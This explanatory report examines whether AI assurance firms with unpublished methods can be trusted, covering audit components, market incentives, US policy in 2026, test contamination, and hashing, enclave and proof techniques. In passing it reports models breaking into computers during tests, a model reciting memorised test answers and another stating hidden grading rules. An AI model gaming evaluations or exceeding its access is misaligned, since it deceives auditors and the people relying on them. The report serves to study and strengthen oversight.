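# Can AI assurance firms with proprietary, unpublished methods be trusted?

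## What AI assurance firms sell and what they keep secret

AI assurance is the practice of measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the company behind it, and telling others how much trust it deserves. Developers do some of this work themselves, as do the companies that use their products. An AI assurance firm is an outside organisation that does it for a fee and reports a conclusion, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike or that a developer keeps proper control over who can change its model. Many of these firms do not publish their methods, so anyone who acts on a report has to take part of it on trust, and how much depends on what the firm sold and what it withheld.

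### The terms and the parties

Assurance is the broadest term and covers everything from a review of a company's paperwork to months of testing. An audit is narrower. The auditor gathers evidence about a system or organisation and draws a conclusion about it against stated requirements. An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion that a client's claims or internal controls meet stated criteria. In certification, an outside body states that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. In accreditation, a body, usually a national one, examines the certifiers, laboratories and inspectors themselves and finds them competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

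Sellers often combine these. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the company AIUC recently announced a package of two, as Desai wrote in *Schellman CEO* (2026). The first is a SOC 2 examination, an attestation in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security. The second is a certificate against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, with technical tests of the agents that are repeated every quarter. A customer told only that a vendor "passed its audit" cannot tell which of the two the vendor means.

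Suppose a bank wants to buy a loan-scoring system, which reads an application and estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank worries that the scores are wrong or unfair to women. The developer hires an assurance firm, which tests the system and writes a report, and the developer shows the report to the bank. The developer is the client, the assurance firm is the auditor, and the bank is a relying party, meaning that it acts on a report it did not commission. The bank's insurer and regulator are relying parties too. Loan applicants also depend on the audit, though most of them will never hear of it.

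If the bank hires the firm itself, it can set the questions, but it may have trouble getting the firm access, because the developer has to open its system to an auditor it did not choose. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance providers often struggle to get the information they need, partly because developers fear exposing their commercial secrets. The access they get ranges from the inner workings of the model to a set of documents. Two firms can therefore both sell "an audit" of the loan scorer when one has run the model on thousands of applications and the other has only read the developer's policies.

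### The five parts of an audit

Any audit has five parts, and firms keep some more secret than others. The table lists the parts for the loan-scoring system, using invented details.

| Part | What it is | In the loan-scoring audit | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The requirements against which the auditor judges the system | Changing an applicant's sex, and nothing else, must not move the score by more than one point | Anyone |
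| Procedure | The steps the auditor follows to judge whether the system meets the criteria | Draw a sample of applications, score each one twice with only the sex changed, compare the two scores | The client, in outline |
| Test materials | The particular prompts, datasets and scoring rules | The applications in the sample, and the rule for counting a failure | Nobody outside the firm |
| Working papers | The auditor's own record of what it did, what it found and why the conclusion follows | Logs of every run, a note on 40 applications that the auditor threw out, a senior colleague's review | Nobody outside the firm |
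| Conclusion | What the auditor reports | "The system meets the criteria", with any exceptions | Anyone, for the certificate; the client, for the full report |

Firms depart from this usual pattern in both directions. Criteria are public when they come from a law or a technical standard. The UK government gives the example of the British Standards Institution, whose algorithm auditing service is based on a series of technical standards, including ISO/IEC 24027 for measuring bias. Anyone can buy that standard and read how it approaches the problem. A firm at the other end scores systems on a scale it invented and keeps secret. The bank learns from the firm's certificate that the loan scorer passed, but not which criteria it met.

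The procedure is usually only partly secret. A client normally learns the outline, because the auditor has to explain what access it needs and for how long, but the outline can leave out important details such as sample size. Suppose the loan scorer treats men and women differently in one application out of every 200, because of an odd interaction with part-time work. An auditor who draws 50 applications at random has about a 22% chance of finding at least one such case. With 500 applications, the chance is about 92%. On paper, both auditors followed the same procedure and applied the same criteria, and if neither found a case, both can report that they tested for bias and found none.

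Firms guard their test materials most closely, and they usually keep their working papers confidential too. The working papers often contain the client's secrets as well as the auditor's, because a record of how the model behaved also shows how it works. Courts and inspectors can sometimes demand these papers, but the bank cannot.

A developer will gladly put the short form of a conclusion, a certificate or seal, on its website. The full report, with its scope and exceptions, goes to the client and anyone the client chooses to show it to. For example, companies typically release a SOC 2 report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and accountants offer a shorter version, SOC 3, for everyone else. So the bank can usually read the criteria and the conclusion, but has to take the three parts that connect them on trust.

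### Why buyers cannot easily judge the service

Competition may not take customers away from assurance firms that do poor work in secret. The economist George Akerlof explained why in his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", which used the example of used cars. Buyers who can't tell whether a car is sound offer a price that fits the average car for sale. Owners who know their cars are sound find that price too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more of the better cars leave the market.

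The same can happen with audits. Suppose a thorough audit of the loan scorer costs a firm £100,000 and a shallow one costs £20,000. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay £140,000 for the thorough audit and £30,000 for the shallow one. If half the firms are thorough and the buyer doesn't know which half, an audit is worth £85,000 to the buyer on average. At that price, a thorough firm loses £15,000 per audit while a shallow one makes £65,000. The shallow firm can match its better competitors' price or charge far less to win work. Thorough firms then close or start doing shallow audits, and the price falls towards £30,000.

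The slide can be avoided. On the same figures, thorough firms can cover their costs as long as buyers believe that at least 64% of the market is thorough. Even then, they earn less than the firms that skimp, so they still have a reason to skimp.

Buyers find out that a car is bad when it breaks down, but the quality of an audit stays hidden after the purchase. A bank's lending system approves some loans and refuses others whether the audit was shallow or thorough. Unfairness to some group of applicants comes to light only if somebody compares thousands of decisions, and the bank wanted an audit because it could not easily do that itself. Even when a fault surfaces, the auditor may reply that it lay outside the scope of the audit, or that the developer has updated the model since.

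Akerlof also wrote that guarantees, brand names and licences help such markets work. AI assurance has few of these so far. The UK government found that certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but that their quality is hard to judge and none comes from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. It also found that technical standards are still being developed and that some firms train their auditors in-house because they can't find useful courses. Much of the work is bespoke, so one client's good experience is a poor guide for the next. Clients must therefore rely largely on the firm's name. According to the government, the British public cares as much about who does the assurance as about how they do it. A name becomes a reliable guide when failures become public and damage the firm's reputation, but a failed audit can go unnoticed for years.

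Auditors can't fully see the quality of their own work either. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in its introduction that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. An honest firm may therefore be wrong about its own method, and if the method is unpublished, outsiders who might have found the error can't check it.

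It is harder to establish whether bad auditors are already driving out good ones in this market. Auditors fear it. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor published by Federal News Network, argues that a credible audit market protects the public and also stops careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly. This is weak evidence by itself, because an established auditor gains from any rule that keeps cheaper rivals out, but it is the complaint one would expect if Akerlof's mechanism were at work.

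### The size and state of the market

The best figures are British and somewhat old. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and estimated their 2024 gross value added (the value of their output minus the inputs they buy) at about £1.01 billion. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people. The average company therefore has about 24 people and adds £1.9 million in value, but sizes vary widely because the market includes both large consultancies and start-ups. The roadmap also gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms; the larger count presumably includes foreign companies and firms for which assurance is a sideline. The government considers the British market larger, relative to the size of the economy, than the American, German or French one.

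The 524 companies supply all kinds of assurance goods and services, and the government describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market. The billion pounds is therefore a poor measure of how much outside auditing takes place.

The same caution applies to the projection of £18.8 billion by 2035, which reads more like a target than a forecast. The market would have to grow by about 30% a year for eleven years to reach it, and the government says this depends on Britain first removing the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The department that published the projection is also responsible for growing the sector.

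The UK government, which promotes the industry, called the quality of the goods and services on sale "currently unclear". It also cited a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This figure covers tools, such as methods for scoring fairness or explaining a model's output. It is not a failure rate for auditors, though people quote it as one, because a careful auditor might reject a bad tool or know its limits. The figure does support a narrower worry that an auditor who follows a respectable-looking published tool exactly can still measure the wrong thing. If the firm keeps its procedure secret, nobody relying on the audit can find out which tool it used. The government considered professional registration for auditors, certification of their processes and accreditation of their firms,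 and chose to begin with registration.

### What drives demand in 2026

The British estimate covers 2024, so it excludes any business that has since come from the United States, where outside audits of AI became a political cause in 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord's name, "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

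*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of controls that the signatories commit to. First, a company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during and after training, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. These controls should also keep the models from breaking into other people's computers, which models from three of the signatories had recently done or come close to doing during tests. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

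All of this is voluntary. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as three instructions to the companies, the last being "police yourselves".

The third layer creates a lot of new work for assurance firms, but the accord does not define who may do it. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, complained in November that the signatories had not settled who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited assessors would send it customers. The complaint still holds up, because anyone can check it against the published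 terms. Desai also wants assessors to explain their methods, a request that is less clearly in an auditor's interest.

A second gap concerns the relying parties. According to a more detailed wire story by the Indian agency ANI, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories declare that the four layers will give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. Yet the external auditor reports to a committee of the client's board, and neither ANI nor Mascellino mentions any duty to publish the findings. A company could meet these terms with an auditor whose method is secret and whose report is never published. Customers and the public would then learn only that an audit took place.

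Legislators have proposed going further than the White House. They usually propose "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check AI developers under some form of public licence. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a federal draft from June 2026 that would require the developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and submit to a form of third-party audit. The director of CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, would license and oversee the verifiers. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

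Accounts differ on what the verifiers would check. Nextgov describes audits of whether developers comply with the transparency rules. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, compares the audit to a crash test of the product and expressly denies that it checks whether a laboratory kept its word. The writers may have seen different drafts; a text of 22 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a new title. The difference matters for secrecy because an auditor who checks a developer's conduct against the developer's own published plan loses little by showing everyone its procedure. Crash tests, however, need test materials, which are what firms are least willing to show.

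*A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would require large developers to undergo an audit every six months and would shield the verifiers from liability. Depending on its scope, the shield could weaken the guarantee, one of Akerlof's remedies, because anyone who lost money by relying on a careless audit might have nobody to sue.

Several states have plans of their own. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which, according to IAPP, differs from similar laws in California and New York by requiring independent third-party audits. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan agreed in June to fit their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, together and to propose standards for outside assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Fathom,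 a nonprofit, backs SB 813. It promotes a plan, described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), that would give developers some immunity from lawsuits if they submit to voluntary testing by outside panels. Virginia has so far ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether the state should set up a framework for outside verifiers and, if so, whether it could license them.

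## Deciding which parts of a method may stay secret

Assurance firms and their clients usually give four reasons for keeping a method secret: developers could train their models on the test, the test may contain dangerous knowledge, publication might expose the client's trade secrets, and competitors might copy the firm's work. Each reason applies to only some parts of an audit, so a buyer who is told that a method is proprietary should ask which parts are secret and from whom.

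### Tests that developers can train on

A test question loses value once the developer of the tested model has it. If the question and its answer get into the training data, the model can reproduce the answer from memory, and its score no longer shows how it would handle a new case. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect training text in bulk. An auditor who queries a model through the developer's ordinary interface gives the developer a readable copy of every question. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, warn that even a contract forbidding the developer to keep logs can be breached by accident.

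*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 published programming tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Contamination may explain only part of these drops because, as *CleanScore* (2026) points out, a new version of a question can be harder than the original.

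A second experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is harder to explain away. The researchers took four base models, which developers release before teaching them to follow instructions, and let each keep writing after it had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers, though none of these were in its prompt. It reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems and 80% of a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, the model's average score over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. That correction is severe, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. Two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less.

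There is also evidence that contamination matters less than people fear. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original test questions and again on paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. *GIM* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.97 between the public and private halves of its test. However, Xiao and Cheng's models are several generations old, and developers had probably had little chance to train on the public half of *GIM*'s test because it was new.

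Rankings are also the wrong measure for an auditor, who usually compares one system with a fixed pass mark. If the mark is 80% and memorised answers lift every system from 75% to 82%, the ranking stays the same and every system wrongly passes. Xiao and Cheng also analysed models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, as a client willing to cheat for a certificate might do. After a correction for differences in difficulty, those trained in the standard way scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases. One model fell 17 places on the mathematics test when paraphrases replaced the originals.

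A firm has good reason to hide its test items from developers, but hidden items can still contain material that models have trained on. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private medical test built from published case reports. The reports are already in the web text that developers train on, so the test is compromised from the start. A buyer should ask what the firm made its items from and how many developers have already received them. Once the firm retires an item, this reason for secrecy no longer applies.

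### Clients who prepare for a known test

A client can also exploit a published procedure without having the exact questions, as Volkswagen did with US emissions tests. Regulators had published the laboratory driving cycle, including the speed at each moment. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. It turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

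A secret driving cycle would have been harder for Volkswagen's software to detect, but the people who exposed the fraud relied on public rules. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the limit. Because the limit and the laboratory procedure were public, they could see that a car that passed the laboratory test was exceeding the limit on the road. The European Union later added a road test whose rules are public, but manufacturers still can't predict the exact drive because traffic, weather and route vary.

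AI models can learn a known test without anyone programming them to. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task whose instructions called for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

Credit rating agencies revealed even more to their clients. Before 2008, banks that bundled mortgages into securities wanted as much of each bundle as possible to carry the top rating, AAA. The agencies published their criteria and let the banks run the rating models themselves, so a bank could adjust a bundle and try again until it only just passed. In *The Big Short* (2010), Michael Lewis describes how banks exploited the agencies' use of borrowers' average credit score, for which 615 was good enough. A bank could reach that average with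 borrowers who all scored about 615, or with a mixture of scores around 550 and 680, which was much more likely to produce large losses. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Gaming was only one cause, since the models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

In a 2012 paper, the economists John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 complex securities. They found that a leading rating agency had often given the AAA rating to a larger share of a security than its own model supported, and that the securities with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Keeping the model secret would not have prevented this harm, which came from unpublished judgement that the agency applied on top of its published model. Griffin and Tang could measure the harm because they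 had the model to compare the ratings with.

These cases bear on a disagreement about AI audits. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, insist that the criteria be standardised and public, because a reader can't interpret a pass without knowing what the system passed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to protect the criteria against gaming. A firm can meet most of both demands by separating the requirement from the method of measuring it. The bank in the loan-scoring example needs to know that changing an applicant's sex must not move the score by more than one point. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which applications the auditor will use. The auditor also shouldn't judge the scorer by an average, because a developer can meet the limit on average by letting errors in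 opposite directions cancel out.

### Dangerous knowledge and the client's secrets

To check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an auditor needs questions, and often answers, that could themselves help someone make one. These have to stay secret for as long as they remain dangerous, which may be forever, but the criteria for judging the model don't. The industry consortium MLCommons separated the two in AILuminate, its test for harmful answers. According to *Double Blind Evals*, MLCommons working groups wrote the list of hazards and the rules for what counts as a violation, while outside suppliers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms. Even working group members generally did not see the prompts.

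Few audits involve such material. Loan applications, for example, would not help anyone make a weapon, though they may contain personal data, which is a separate reason not to publish them. If a firm that audits hiring or lending tools cites "security" as its reason for secrecy, it should be able to name the harm that publication would do.

The client's trade secrets are a more common obstacle. Lam and colleagues report that most audits publish neither their procedure nor their outcome, often because the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement with the client. But the client's secrets are mainly things the auditor saw, such as model weights, training data and internal emails, and describing the auditor's method usually wouldn't reveal them. For example, the sentence "We scored 500 applications twice, changing only the applicant's sex" doesn't reveal how the scorer works.

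Some audits require little access to the client's secrets. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to choose inputs, send them to the system and record the outputs. This doesn't expose the model's internals, and the evidence plainly comes from the system itself. But an auditor needs internal records to establish what the developers intended or whether they follow good practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive records to a few members of the audit team, on the client's premises and under a non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while the client's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full one.

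A client can also waive its own confidentiality. If an auditor tells the bank that it is willing to explain its procedure but the developer forbids it, the bank can ask the developer for permission and draw its own conclusions if the developer refuses.

### The firm's commercial advantage

A good test costs money to develop. If rivals can copy it the day it appears, firms have less reason to pay for the next one, and the industry's methods may stagnate. This is a fair argument for protecting software and test items, and perhaps for giving a firm a year or two's head start with a new procedure, but a poor one for hiding a procedure indefinitely. At least two firms have published a good deal about their methods.

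The first is BABL AI, a company in Iowa that audits algorithms. Lam and colleagues wrote their framework there, and the company used it to audit hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit. The framework sets out what counts as a criterion, what the client must submit, how the audit proceeds and what the auditor is responsible for. It also discloses that, in the version BABL AI proposes, the client does the testing and the auditor checks the evidence, which a client or relying party might dislike.

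The second is Eticas, which sells software for bias audits under the same law. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes what the company learned from building that software and studying other firms' audits. The law lets an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in New York can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. It also doesn't say where the data must come from, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected from the figures in some published audits that the data was not from New York. The paper also explains which extra measurements Eticas uses and why.

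These two cases show that firms can publish their methods, but they don't show that doing so is profitable. Neither firm gave everything away, and Eticas still charges for its software. But a thorough firm has a commercial reason to publish at least its sample sizes. If buyers can't see that it tested 500 applications and its rival only 50, they have no reason to pay it more.

### What outsiders find when they can look

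*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also shows how other people can use a published method. Its researchers repeated Schaeffer and Räuker's investigation of whether Kimi models know hidden grading rules. Schaeffer and Räuker had found that the newer model stated such rules in 23% of its attempts and its predecessor in none. The repeat, which gave each model one attempt per task, found them in 14% of tasks for the newer model and 2% for the older one. The newer model again stated the rules more often, but the difference was somewhat smaller, which matters to anyone planning to act on the first figure. Nobody could have learned this if Schaeffer and Räuker had kept their procedure secret.

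Publishing a method and its data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Xiao and Cheng worked with answers that another team had collected and released. On one of the four tests, they noticed that even clean models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the paraphrased questions, because paraphrasing had made them harder for every model. An auditor who missed this would have accused honest developers of training on the test. If the method and data had been secret, those developers would have had little evidence to defend themselves with.

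In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, and cryptographers adopted this as a rule. Ignoring it tends to leave systems vulnerable. For example, the chipmaker NXP kept secret the cipher in its Mifare Classic cards, which many cities used for public transport. In 2007 and 2008, researchers reconstructed the cipher from the chip and found it weak enough to let them copy cards.

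In an audit, the procedure corresponds to the cipher and the test items to the key. Suppose the auditor draws loan applications at random from a large pool, and the developer knows everything except which ones will be drawn. The developer's only reliable way to pass is to make the scorer treat men and women alike across the whole pool, which is what the bank wanted. If a procedure stops working once the client has read it, the auditor should find a better one.

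### Publishing a hash of the protocol

A firm can commit to a method without publishing it. The easiest way uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string.

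Suppose the auditor of the loan scorer decides that the system may fail on one application in the sample and still pass. Before testing, the auditor saves a file that contains only the character 1 and publishes its SHA-256 hash, which begins 6b86b273. The system then fails on two applications. The client complains, and the auditor is tempted to say that the limit was originally two. But the hash of a file that contains only the character 2 begins d4735e3a, so anyone who asks for the file and hashes it will see that it doesn't match the published hash.

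This example is too simple to use as it stands, because a curious developer could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. The auditor prevents that by adding a long random string to the file. The full process has four steps:

1. The auditor writes down the whole protocol, including the source of the test cases, their number, the scoring rules, the pass mark and the grounds for throwing out a case, and adds the random string.
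2. Before touching the client's system, the auditor lodges the hash in a dated public register that it cannot alter.
3. The auditor runs the test and keeps the logs.
4. The auditor gives the protocol and the random string to a regulator, who recomputes the hash and compares the protocol with the logs.

The last comparison matters because the hash alone proves only what the plan was. A dishonest auditor could also lodge ten hashes for ten protocols and reveal the most flattering, so the register should accept only one hash per audit. The auditor could write "an adequate sample" and decide later what that means, so the protocol has to give numbers. To stop anyone hand-picking the sample, the protocol can fix the list of applications and use a public lottery draw on a later date to choose which ones the auditor tests. These steps take very little effort, and a firm that refuses should have to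 explain why.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software running inside, using a key its manufacturer vouches for. The client and the auditor can both check that signature, send in their secrets and receive only the result.

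OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which was then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. Each side first supplied a mock version of its secret file, with the right format and invented contents. A researcher used the mock files to write the test code. Both sides read and approved the code, checked the enclave's signature and sent the real files. The enclave ran the test, released the result to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computation.

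GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so no real secrets were involved. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic could read the evaluation code. The arrangement would therefore have hidden the institute's questions but not its procedure.

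*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test with real secrets. Google DeepMind put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, tested it with AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. The design also lets an auditor black out sensitive lines of its code. Software checks that those lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

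The pilot fell short of its own design. *Double Blind Evals* reports that the team could not inspect all of Google's own code or check it against the approved list, and that AVERI went ahead knowing this. Google also ran the cloud service and provided the service that signed and verified the record of what had run. In theory, a cloud company can cheat an enclave only by colluding with the chipmaker. Here the cloud company was also the client, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends.

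The enclave adds less than 5% to the computing time, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Legal agreements and code review take most of the effort. An outsider such as the bank can check that software with a certain hash ran in the enclave, but this is of little use unless somebody the bank trusts has read the software.

### Proving the score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the secrets behind it. For an audit, the statement could be that a model with a certain hash scored 94% on a test with a certain hash. The reader can check this without having access to the model or trusting the maker of the chip it ran on.

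*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove a model's test score without revealing its weights. Software turns the model's calculations into a list of equations. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and runs the model on the test. For each answer, the developer produces a proof that weights with that hash gave the answer, then bundles the proofs with the score. If a customer later suspects that the developer has swapped the certified model for a cheaper one, the customer can pick an answer and ask the developer to prove that it came from the same weights.

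South and colleagues kept the model's weights secret and the test questions public. A firm with a secret test would also have to keep the questions secret within the proof and publish a hash of them. Their examples were small. The largest was a language model with roughly GPT-2's design.

Costs have since fallen considerably. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters on a text of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. If the loan scorer ran on such a model and each application were that long, proving two scores for each of 500 applications would take one graphics processor about 26 hours and cost $64. Proving the output is 41 to 50 times slower than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times slower for the published systems that report a slowdown.

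However, Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg also describes, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, though, each proof checks only one token.

A harder problem is that most of these systems prove the output of a simplified model that calculates in whole numbers, while customers get the original, which doesn't (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). In one of Solberg's tests, the two versions ranked the same next token first only 86% of the time. Song proposes checking random samples of the real calculation instead, but at its default settings this method would let a provider skip just under half of the work and still pass.

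### Which parts may stay secret, from whom and for how long

Even if all three techniques worked perfectly, they would show only that the auditor followed its method. Suppose the auditor of the loan scorer samples only from full-time workers, but the scorer treats men and women differently only when they work part-time. The auditor publishes the hash, runs the test in an enclave and proves the score, and every check succeeds even though the scorer is unfair. Only someone who reads the protocol and understands lending would notice the flaw, so somebody independent has to read it, whether that is the public, an accreditor bound to confidentiality or a regulator's inspector.

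The table applies these arguments to the five parts of an audit. The time limits are judgements, since no law or standard sets them.

| Part | Is secrecy defensible? | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No. A pass means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what the system passed | Nobody | Not at all |
| Procedure | Only for details that would let the client recognise or prepare for the test, or that are new and costly to develop. Sample sizes and exclusion rules belong in the report | The client, for details that help it prepare; competitors, for new techniques | Until the test is over; a year or two for new techniques |
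| Test materials | Yes, if the auditor will use them again or they are dangerous or personal | Developers and the public, but not a regulator or accreditor with suitable clearance | Until the auditor retires them; indefinitely if they are dangerous or personal |
| Working papers | Yes, because they contain the client's secrets | Competitors and the public, but not a regulator or a reviewer bound to confidentiality | As long as the client's secrets keep their value |
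| Conclusion | No, and this includes the scope and the exceptions. The auditor may hold back details of a security hole | Nobody who sees the certificate; for a security hole, everyone except the client and its regulator | Until the client has fixed the hole |

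## Reading an audit report whose method is not published

The developer of the loan scorer may have good reasons to keep the auditor's procedure and test items from the bank. The bank can still learn a lot from an audit report that contains ten facts, none of which would help a client cheat or a rival copy the auditor's technique. The bank should ask for any that are missing. Audits of hiring tools in New York City show how much a missing fact can change the meaning of a published result.

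### What the report must disclose

The table lists the ten facts, with invented entries for the loan scorer.

| Fact | Entry for the loan scorer | What could be wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 4.2, as customers used it on 3 March | The developer has since replaced the model |
| Scope and exclusions | Personal loans; no business loans or joint applications | The auditor never tested the product the bank wants |
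| Criteria | Changing only the applicant's sex must not move the score by more than one point | The system passed an easier requirement |
| Kind of access | The auditor submitted applications and read the scores, but did not see the model or its training data | The auditor only read documents |
| Source of data | The auditor drew the sample at random from all applications received in 2025 | The developer chose the applications |
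| Sample size | 500 applications, with two scores for each | The auditor tested 50 |
| Missing data | The auditor threw out 40 further applications that gave no income | The failures were among those 40 |
| Uncertainty | No failures found; the true failure rate is probably below 0.6% | The auditor had a lucky sample |
| Expiry | 3 March next year, or earlier if the developer changes the model | The result is out of date |
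| Who could change the text | The developer corrected two errors of fact and had no say over the conclusion | The developer softened the findings |

An audit result needs a margin of error even when the auditor finds no failures. If an auditor finds none in 500 randomly drawn applications, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the sample is only 50 applications, the rate could be almost 6%.

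A report's expiry date matters more for AI than for most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an advanced AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A calendar date alone isn't enough, since the developer might replace the model the day after the audit.

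Brundage and colleagues also point out that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their confidential information, usually under contracts the public never sees. They think a client should be able to correct factual errors but not press the auditor to change its conclusions. A reader can't tell whether the client corrected errors or influenced the conclusions unless the auditor discloses what the client saw before publication and what changed after the client saw it.

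Three published standards cover parts of the list. STREAM (2025) applies to the reports that developers publish with new models, specifically to tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, a report must give enough detail to interpret a score, such as what the test contains, how the testers graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability and how well people did on the same test. A developer can meet the standard with tests it ran itself, so the standard is little help in judging an auditor's independence.

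Audit cards, which Leon Staufer and three colleagues proposed in 2025, focus on the circumstances of an audit. A card's six headings cover the auditor's identity, the scope, the method, the access, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the auditor's access to the model. AEF-1, from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, including rules on payment and conflicts of interest.

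The bank would therefore find STREAM most useful for questions about test design and uncertainty, and the other two for questions about access and control over the text. None of the three is mainly about lending or hiring tools, where gaps in applicants' records can decide the result.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

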